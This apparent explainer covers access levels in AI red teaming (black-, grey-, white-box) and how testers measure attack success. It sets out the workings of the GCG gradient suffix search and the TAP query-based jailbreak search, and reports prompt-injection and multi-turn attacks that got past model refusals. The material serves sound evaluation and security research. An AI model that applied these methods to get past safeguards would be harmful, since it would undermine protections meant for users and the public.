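# Black-box and white-box red teaming of AI systems, and when to test on a local copy of an open model

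## What testers can see: black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail to find and measure its weaknesses. AI companies red-team their own products and invite government institutes and private firms to do the same. A red team's findings depend on how much access it has. Some teams can only type into the finished product and read its answers, while others can read and change the numbers inside the model. A team without access to the product's model may still download a different one and practise on it using its own machines, but it then has to decide how far the results apply to the product.

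CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope. If the bank is worried that a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files instead, since lockpicks would only make them look suspicious. The bank has to choose which tools to provide, and that choice determines which weaknesses the exercise can reveal.

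The AI counterpart of that choice is the threat model, a description of the system, its possible weaknesses, the people involved and the harm that could follow. One of CSET's examples is an office assistant that can read and send email and see private company data. Attackers who know something about the system might try to make it send them that data. In another example, a general chatbot gives a member of the public false legal advice. No attacker is involved, so a test built for the office assistant would miss the problem.

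### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model answers questions. When text goes in, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers and passes them on. These intermediate values, called activations, vary with the input.

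The last layer produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software computes exp(z) for each logit z and divides it by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole step. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next. The user sees the chosen tokens but usually not the probabilities.

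Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight w against its slope, to w − η · (slope), where η is a small step size. The same calculus applies to the input, so an attacker who can compute gradients can work out which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. That calculation has to run on a machine that holds the weights.

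### Attacks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the agent. An agent is a model with software that lets it take actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of injection "indirect" because the attacker controls something the system reads instead of typing to it. The taxonomy also uses "prompt injection" for cases where a user types the overriding instruction straight into the chat. The payload is the text or file that carries any of these attacks.

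Red teams often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated way of judging. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into this rate: a target system with its settings, a set of harmful requests, a method that rewrites those requests into attacks, and a judge that marks each response as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model, and it is always a stand-in for the standard the testers care about. A team that counted every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a success could measure the rate very precisely without learning whether the system produces harmful answers.

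Attack success rates also depend on how testers count attempts. If a jailbreak works on 5% of single tries, it will work at least once in twenty independent tries about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. One team could report 5% and another 64% for the same weakness, and both would be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want a threat model to specify three things before anyone compares rates: what counts as success, which harmful requests the test draws on, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information and resources. Those conditions include access, because a success rate measured with access to the model's weights doesn't show how often an attacker with only a chat window would succeed.

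### The model and the product around it

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chatbot made from a general-purpose model, content filters and a user interface. The live system usually also has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer or the application's designer places before the user's words. Input filters can stop a request before it reaches the model, and output filters can hold back an answer. Tools let the model search, run code or send messages. The operator also monitors the running system for performance or safety problems.

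When such a product declines a request, the cause may be the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, and these can look alike from outside. Failures can also have many causes. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose assistant runs on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a searchable document store, customers' histories and a tool that carries out transactions behind policy checks. Over several weeks, it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be in the model's weights, through poisoned training data or a model update, or elsewhere in the system, such as a corrupted document, a prompt injection or a gap in the transaction tool's policy checks.

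People use the phrase "base model" for two different things. During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, and during post-training it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Many researchers call the model at the end of pre-training the base model. A clearer name is the pretrained checkpoint, since a checkpoint is a saved snapshot of the weights. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "base model" for the underlying model on which a firm has built its product, which has normally gone through both stages.

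A commissioner who asks for a test of "the base model" could get a test of either the pretrained checkpoint or the underlying model. A harmful answer from the underlying model would be evidence of a broken safeguard, but the same answer from a pretrained checkpoint would not, because the checkpoint has had no training to refuse.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definitions for red teaming. With black-box access, a tester can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, which may include token probabilities, some activations or the input embeddings (the lists of numbers the model converts tokens into). White-box access is full access, so the tester can read the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model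 (train it further on new examples).

Casper and colleagues add two categories of their own. "De facto white-box" access lets a tester run any process on the model indirectly, for instance through an interface to the developer's servers, but not copy its parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers). They describe it as a very light shade of grey. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: documentation, source code, training data, the results of internal tests. They matched each kind of access to the techniques it permits:

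| Access | What the tester gains | Techniques it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Fixed test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks developed on another model, automated searches without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, often token probabilities | Searches that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Indirect use of weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations, study of the model's internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
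| White-box | The weights themselves | Copying the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data, earlier results | Review of methods and training data, tests aimed at gaps in earlier ones |

From black-box to white-box, each row includes the techniques in the rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate: it allows no queries by itself, and a developer can grant it alongside any of the others. De facto white-box access differs from full white-box access only in that testers cannot copy the model. Developers who fear theft have reason to impose this restriction, and testers lose very little by it as long as the interface really does allow arbitrary processes.

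Black-box access, the top row, also allows stronger attacks than it appears to. A tester with only a chat window can use attacks that somebody developed from the gradients of a different model, which requires white-box access to that model. Some serious attacks need no access to a model's internals at all. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools among the high-impact attacks that work with black-box access. Persistent backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants for later use, often require more access.

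Access to the model is only part of what an evaluator needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as one of three dimensions, next to information about the model and the time allowed for the work. They then combine the three into access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with what they call minimal information, such as the system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, and the developer's assertions about its own tests. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.
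- **AL2** adds token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a view of the filters' responses. The developer also describes its evaluation methods in detail. The minimum time stays the same.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports. The evaluator gets more than 20 business days.

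Charnock and colleagues wrote these levels with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. The levels are the authors' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently. The labels are also less exact than they appear. AL1 is labelled as "minimal" information, yet for safeguards it includes the filters' design and performance figures, which count as "substantial" on the authors' own scale.

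Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another only up to a point. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they reduce random variation in the results, so fewer samples are needed. Extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. A backdoor remains very hard to find through queries alone, even for evaluators who have the full training dataset and the model's specification.

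### Where the definitions disagree

Other authors define these categories differently. Some differences are only in the names. For example, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses "open-box" for white-box and "closed-box" for black-box. Other differences change what a result means.

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, and an attacker who has the parameters but not the data is grey-box. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained weights are public) without its training data therefore has grey-box knowledge, though Casper and colleagues would define this as white-box access. The NIST definition makes sense for describing the worst possible adversary. For a tester who wants to know what can be done with a model on a given machine,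 the weights matter far more than the data.

"Grey-box" is the least precise of the terms. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to a deployment's records, meaning its logs, system prompts, stored documents and traces of the agent's actions, but not the model's weights. In their example, the financial firm has grey-box access to an assistant, the company that made the model has white-box access, and an outside regulator has black-box access. They treat the categories as rough shorthand, since real investigators often have some kinds of information but not others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, as grey-box information, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. A summary that mentions only "a grey-box evaluation" could therefore refer to token probabilities,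 server logs or a page of reasoning, and a report can avoid this ambiguity by listing what the testers could see.

### Access, method and location

Access, method and location are separate facts about a test, and much of the remaining confusion comes from conflating them. Access is what the tester can reach, method is what the tester does with that access, and location is whose machines run the model. People tend to assume that white-box access goes with gradient methods and a local machine, and black-box access with prompts and a remote server.

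Where a model runs often doesn't determine what kind of access a tester uses. A cloud company may serve an open-weight model through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model. A tester who uses only that API has black-box access to the service, even though the tester could download the weights. With de facto white-box access, a tester can use gradients on a model that never leaves the developer's servers. Another tester may have the weights on their own computer and only type prompts.

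In the most common mixed case, a team uses gradients to develop an attack on a surrogate, a local model that stands in for one the team cannot open, and then sends the finished attack to a closed product. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" alone fully describes this test. Chouldechova and colleagues use L₀ for the system on which the attacker builds the attack and L for the target. The attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same system and a transfer attack if they differ. A full description gives the tester's access to each system, which here would be white-box access to L₀ and black-box access to L.

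### Four hard cases

Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks that use such scores as black-box, and reserve "decision-based" for attacks in which only the final label comes back. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues call this access grey-box, which fits language models better because the probabilities can show progress that the text doesn't. When two versions of a prompt both end in a refusal, for example, a tester who sees the probabilities may find that the first word of a compliant answer became more likely, rising from 0.1% to 4%, and so know which version to develop. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could also use the probabilities to infer details of the model's architecture. Because usage differs, it helps to check whether scores were returned with the answers when comparing two "black-box" results.

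A fine-tuning interface is harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, the provider computes the gradients and updates a copy of the weights, and the customer can then query the changed model but never sees the weights or gradients. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need at least de facto white-box access. They give OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5, an older model, as an example of a process that reaches the parameters through an API, and add that broader testing would need more customisable interfaces. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function as white-box.

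Whether fine-tuning access counts as grey-box or white-box depends on how much control the tester has over training. Some testers supply only the data and leave the provider's procedure to determine how the weights change, while others also supply the loss function, which defines what counts as an error. Ordinary commercial services offer the first kind of access, so it seems fairer to call it "grey-box" and to state that the tester altered the model. Otherwise readers may mistake failures of the altered copy for failures of the model everyone else is using.

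Developers sometimes let evaluators query a helpful-only version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, which fits the definitions: although ordinary customers can't use this version, the evaluator still sends text and reads text. Switching off a filter is also black-box access in their scheme, while seeing the filter's response to each prompt is grey-box and inspecting the filter separately from the model is white-box.

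Brundage and colleagues list these low-mitigation variants separately from production variants, which have every safeguard in place. Testing the helpful-only version measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, while testing the production variant measures what a user can get it to do. A model can score high on dangerous tasks in the first test and still have a very low attack success rate in the second.

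The last case is an open-weight model that testers run on their own machines but only prompt. They have white-box access to a local copy but use a black-box method. Such a test can be sensible, but it provides only the kind of evidence a query test can. If the team reports "white-box testing, no failures found", readers will assume that someone computed gradients, examined activations or tried to fine-tune the refusals away. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose both their access and their methods, and this case shows why disclosing only one can mislead. An accurate entry would read "weights available, prompts only, no filters or system prompt from the live product".

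## What a test of the production system can show

Anyone with an account can run black-box tests on the production system, with its filters, system prompt, tools and monitoring in place. A company needs these tests to find out, for example, whether customers can get dangerous instructions out of its chatbot today.

Testing the input filter and the model separately doesn't show how many attacks would beat both. Suppose a fifth of a team's attacks get past the filter, and a fifth work on the model when the team tests it without the filter. If the two results were independent, 4% of the attacks would beat both, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It would be 20% if the same attacks beat both, and zero if every attack that got past the filter failed on the model. Heavy disguise, for example, may get a request past the filter but make it unintelligible to the model.

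The system prompt can matter as much as the filter. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, some harmless and some with possible military or terrorist uses, then repeated 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. The wording of the system prompt moved the refusal rate by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other developers. A team that tests a model under its own system prompt may therefore learn very little about a product that uses a different one.

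A confirmed failure on the live target proves that the weakness exists in that version under those conditions. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent 480 requests for restricted biomedical information to each of five commercial systems and used a program to grade how much technical detail came back. Two people also graded 250 of the responses and judged that about 15% of those the program had marked as detailed disclosures were not. So someone should read an apparent failure before the team reports it.

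### Refusals by the filter and by the model

When a live system declines a request, a tester usually wants to know which part declined it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, divides refusals into two categories. In a system-level refusal, the system blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it won't help.

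Sometimes the interface shows whether a refusal came from the model or from the provider's filter. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a tester asking OpenAI's o4-mini, through Microsoft's Azure service, how to hunt down a human. Azure returned an error code and a message that its content filter had been triggered, so the question never reached the model. The researchers counted this as a refusal but flagged it as coming from the provider. The source is harder to identify when a filter replaces an answer with a polite apology, because a tester who looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will attribute the apology to the model.

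Zhu and colleagues' tests of five systems show how much a result can depend on whether blocked requests are counted. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol returned visible blocks, on 93 of 480 requests. It gave detailed disclosures in response to 103. That is 21.5% of all 480 requests, which describes the deployed system. It is 26.6% of the 387 requests that got past the block, which describes the answers the model was allowed to write.

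Neither figure is the rate for the model without its filter, because nobody knows what the model would have done with the 93 blocked requests. The rate would be 21.5% if it had refused them all, and 40.8% (196 out of 480) if it had answered them all in detail. The 26.6% figure is a good estimate only if the blocked requests resembled the rest, but a filter is meant to pick out requests that differ. A black-box tester can't narrow the range much further. Casper and colleagues list this as a basic limit of black-box access, which keeps testers from studying a filter separately from the rest of the system.

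Without an error message, a tester can only guess whether a refusal came from the model or from the provider's safeguards. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused far more often than others, and that 99.8% of these models' outright refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this as a sign that the refusals come more from the provider's interface and its safeguards than from the weights. The small effect of the system prompt on Anthropic's models fits that reading. But a model trained to decline on safety grounds could also get the same code every time. A better test would be to send identical prompts to the same model through two providers' services and compare the refusals.

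The question also affects model rankings. In *Toward a safer future*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. It tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers.

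This setup makes sense for the Index's purpose of simulating a motivated attacker, who has no reason to add a filter to a downloaded open-weight model. But it means the Index compares complete systems with bare models, so a gap between a closed and an open model could come from the filter, the model's training or both. A firm that plans to put its own filter in front of an open-weight model can't infer its product's safety from the model's score.

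Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a commercial service can also hide the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. If the production system scores low because of a filter, and not because the model lacks knowledge, the danger returns when the filter fails.

### How many tries a rare failure takes

If each try independently has the same chance p of producing a failure, the chance that n tries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

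| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A test of 300 tries will probably reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred tries, but will probably miss one that happens once in a thousand. A popular product can receive millions of requests a day, so its users may encounter failures that a careful test was unlikely to find.

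The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p when a team sees no failures in n tries. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 300 tries, this 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 300 tries would have no failures at most about 5% of the time. The team can report "no failures in 300 tries, so the rate is probably below 1%", but it can't report that the rate is zero. If it had seen one failure, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

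The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the tries are independent. If the 300 tries were 30 different requests, each sent ten times, and each request either always worked or never did, the repeats would add no information. The team would in effect have made 30 tries, and its upper bound would be about 10%.

Real tests fall between these extremes. The 480 prompts in *BioDisclose* come from only 24 scenarios, each worded in 20 ways, so Zhu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 5, which gave detailed disclosures in 9.2% of cases, the 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 16.7%. Treating all 480 prompts as independent would give roughly 6.6% to 11.7%, which is much too narrow. The resampled interval is about as wide as one from 70 independent prompts.

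All 44 of Claude's failures were in three of the six subject areas. It had none in 80 prompts on pathogens, which would put an upper bound of 3.7% on its failure rate there if the prompts were independent. But the 80 prompts cover only four scenarios. If all wordings of a scenario succeeded or failed together, the upper bound on the share of such scenarios that fail would be 53%. The true share is likely far lower, but readers who see only "0 out of 80" can't tell that the prompts cover so few scenarios.

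The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Casper and colleagues point out that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so testers rely on their own judgment about which inputs are relevant. More samples make the estimate for those inputs more precise, but they don't show how the system responds to a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

### Why the formulas don't cover an attacker who adapts

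An attacker can read a refusal and try something different, so later tries depend on earlier ones and the chance of success changes from one try to the next. If an attack starts with a 0.1% chance of working and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to double it, the chance reaches 51% on the tenth try, and the chance of at least one success in the ten tries is 72%. If the chance stayed at 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be about 1%. The doubling is invented, but the example shows why a low success rate on fixed prompts is a poor measure of how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

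*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test that followed a similar course. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and attacks on infrastructure. All four refused at first, but the investigators kept going, and within 12 hours on each platform they had information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. A test that stopped after the opening requests would have recorded only refusals.

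Adapting the attack can also change which system looks safest. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that ran over several turns. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently. A buyer who compares products by their single-prompt scores could therefore pick the one that is more vulnerable in a long conversation.

Public competitions give some idea of what persistent attackers achieve. The security company Gray Swan pays outsiders to break models in contests and reports the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 challenge, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra, and about 25 against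 Nemotron.

Attack attempts aren't independent, and attackers differ in skill. Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke a model at least once. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill surely explains part of the difference. A success rate averaged over all participants therefore understates what the best attackers can do.

A test can also measure how much a successful attack costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies this measure to four leading models, looking at the price of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The research group broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is easier to interpret than a rate, because whoever commissions the test can compare it with what a likely attacker would spend. It is still an upper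 limit, since a cleverer team might find a cheaper attack, and the results for the other two models show only that these testers did not succeed with their methods.

### Answers that vary and versions that change

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and so how much the answers to identical calls vary. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely still. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

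Testers often set the temperature to zero to make their results easier to repeat, but doing so can hide failures. Suppose that at temperature one, a model opens 60% of its replies to a prompt with a refusal and 40% with an answer. At temperature zero, it would open every reply with a refusal, so the test would miss a failure that users see in a product running at temperature one. Weidener and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sent each prompt five times. If a failure occurs in 10% of replies, five tries have only a 41% chance of catching it, compared with 10% for a single try.

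Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial API. Zhu and colleagues used this setting but warn that the provider can change how it routes requests, its hardware, its moderation rules or the model snapshot behind the same name. They describe their results as a timestamped evaluation of the versions then available. To repeat the test, another team would have to match the exact API identifier, the settings, the dates and the provider's own safeguards, but it can't control those safeguards.

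Changes between versions can be large, and they don't always make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model's refusals separated risky prompts from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching the risky prompts. Customers could see from the version number that something had changed, but a provider may also add a filter or revise the system prompt without announcing it.

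An unnoticed update during a test can also invalidate the team's upper bound on the failure rate. If a provider changes the system after 150 of 300 clean tries, the team has two tests of 150, each with an upper bound of about 2%, and only the later test describes the current product.

The team can look for changes in the system during the test by sending a fixed set of control prompts at the start, at intervals and at the end, and comparing the answers. Small sets can miss small changes, because with two independent samples of 100 answers and a refusal rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points. The team should also log the time, model identifier and settings of every call. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers let outside evaluators keep querying the same model after an update has replaced it, an option that ordinary customers may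 not have.

### Rate limits and query budgets

Providers limit how many calls an account can make to a production system. These rate limits may cap requests per minute, tokens per minute or both, and they often depend on the model and the customer's account. A test's query budget is the number of calls it can make within these limits, its deadline and its funds.

A team with 300 test cases might plan to refine each attack 20 times and draw 10 samples of every refinement, because a single answer is unreliable. That makes 300 × 20 × 10 = 60,000 calls. At 50 calls a minute, the test takes 20 hours if nothing goes wrong and the operator's monitoring doesn't lead to a suspended account. If each call uses 2,000 tokens and the average price is $5 per million tokens, the test costs $600.

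Looking for rare failures takes many more calls. To have a 95% chance, in each of the 300 cases, of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of tries, the team needs about 3,000 tries per case, or 900,000 calls in total. At the same speed, that takes twelve and a half days of continuous testing. Testing agents also takes longer, because each attempt at a task can require many model calls. If an attempt takes 30 calls, the original plan of 60,000 attempts becomes 1.8 million calls and takes 25 days.

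Deadlines can rule out such plans. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also warn that rate limits on commercial access may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

Teams can make fewer calls by drawing fewer samples of the intermediate versions of an attack than of the final one. The team with 300 cases could draw one sample of each of the 20 refinements and ten of the final version, which comes to 300 × (20 + 10) = 9,000 calls, or three hours. However, a version that works 30% of the time will fail on its single sample 70% of the time, and the team may discard it. A sensible compromise is to draw more samples of the versions that come close, such as those that get a partial answer.

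The team also has to choose between trying more requests and repeating each one more often. With 9,000 calls, it could send 9,000 different requests once each, or 3 requests 3,000 times each. Many different requests give a better picture of where the product fails, while repeated calls show how often a particular attack works. Variety is usually more useful for a first look at a product, since repeating a request that never works reveals nothing new. Once an attack has worked, repeating it on the live target is the direct way to find out whether it works reliably or succeeded by chance.

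## Searching for failing inputs with and without gradients

Red teams often use a program to write and refine their attacks, because doing this by hand for hundreds of requests is slow. Two of the best known are Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs the target model's weights, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs only the target model's answers. Researchers disagree about how much the weights help.

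A harmless example illustrates searching both with and without gradients. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to write the word "violet". A tester asks which colour comes last in the rainbow, and the chatbot declines to answer. The tester now wants an input that makes it write the word.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The program adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after the tester's question. It then changes only the suffix, one token at a time.

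To know whether a change helps, the program needs a score. Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model begins its reply with a particular compliant opening, on the theory that a model that starts to comply will usually continue. If the target opening has tokens t₁ to t_H and x is the whole input including the suffix, the loss is

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)]

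GCG looks for the suffix with the lowest loss. In the example, the target could be "It is violet". If each word is a single token and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.0005, the loss is about 8.6. A new suffix that raises the last probability to 0.005 lowers the loss to about 6.3. The chatbot would still almost never write "violet", but the lower loss shows that the search is getting closer.

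Finding a better suffix is harder than finding a better image. An attack on an image classifier can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, so it can follow the gradient in many tiny steps, but a program searching for a suffix has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a suffix of ten, there are 500,000 possible single swaps and about 10⁴⁷ possible suffixes.

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the swaps worth trying:

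1. It represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token now in that position and a 0 for all the others. It then computes the slope of the loss for every entry.
2. A strongly negative slope suggests that putting that token in that position would lower the loss. For each position, the program shortlists the tokens with the most negative slopes.
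3. It picks swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each resulting suffix to measure the actual loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. The gradient might rank "petal" first for some position and "paint" second, even though measuring the loss shows that "petal" makes it worse.

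How a program uses the gradient can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, but it decides in advance which position to change at each step, while GCG considers all positions at once. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open-weight model Llama-2-7B produce exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%.

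A low loss doesn't prove that an attack works, because a model can write the compliant opening and then refuse. Testers still have to judge the full answer.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

TAP, introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), searches through ordinary sentences using three language models. An attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and an evaluator model judges both prompts and answers. Because TAP uses only the target's text, the target can be a closed commercial product.

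In the rainbow example, the attacker model might write three versions of the question: a request for a poem about rainbows, a riddle about a flower and a question about the colour of tomatoes. The evaluator discards the tomato question because its answer wouldn't be "violet", which saves a query. The target receives the other two, and might write a poem that stops at indigo and answer the riddle with "a colour I can't name". The evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means success and ends the search. If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and the attacker model writes several new versions of each, based on the earlier attempts and their scores.

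Mehrotra and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full program succeeded on 84% of harmful requests, using 22.5 queries on average. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. When the attacker model wrote only one new version at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search many times to make up for having fewer prompts.

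TAP uses few enough queries to be practical on a live product with rate limits. In the same study, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, which is feasible only on a model the tester runs. On Llama-2-7B, however, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and TAP on 4%.

### The argument for gradients

One argument that white-box access produces stronger attacks is that a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible swap, while a tester without the weights has to send a query to learn about each one. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box attacks estimate gradients from many queries, which is slower than computing them directly from the weights.

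The argument then assumes that a search with this information finds more failures for the same effort. That is true for image classifiers, where gradient attacks outperform black-box ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that text is harder and that some black-box methods are competitive with gradient attacks on language models.

Testers with white-box access can also use every black-box method, so the access can only add to the failures they find, if they have time to use it.

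If this is right, we can be more confident in a model that withstands gradient attacks than in one that has only withstood query-based attacks. But a gradient attack can also miss failing inputs because the gradient is misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences for image classifiers and found that some only stopped standard gradient methods from working. Attacks adapted to those defences got past seven of the nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year.

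The most doubtful part of the argument, for language models, is the assumption that gradients make the search more effective.

### GCG and TAP on the same tasks

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the two programs on prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an AI agent manages email and files, makes bank transfers, books travel or posts messages in Slack. Each test paired an ordinary request from a user with an attacker's hidden goal, such as deleting a file. Each of the four environments had five user requests and four attacker goals, which made 80 pairs in total. AgentDojo checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, so no one had to judge success from the agent's reply.

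GCG kept a plain statement of the attacker's goal and searched for tokens to put before and after it. TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. The researchers ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times. They also ran "universal" searches, which look for wording that works around many different goals. These are the average success rates:

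| Target | Method | Separate search for each pair | Universal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | GCG, developed on open models | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | TAP | 4.5% | 4.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, TAP did almost twice as well as GCG, even though TAP didn't use the weights. It was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search compared with 1.5 for GCG. The universal version took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG. These times don't reflect all the resources TAP used, since it also relied on GPT-5 to write its attacks.

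GPT-5 was much harder to break, with an average success rate of 4.7% per attempt, but universal TAP succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. Each "attempt" here must include more than one test of an injection, because four single tests at that rate could succeed on at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of pairs. Testing each injection six times would explain the difference.

The direct comparison between GCG and TAP comes from one small model. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run GCG on GPT-5 because its weights are closed, and a software problem kept them from running TAP on a third model, Gemma3-4B. TAP's advantage also varied by environment, and in the email and file environment, universal GCG did at least as well.

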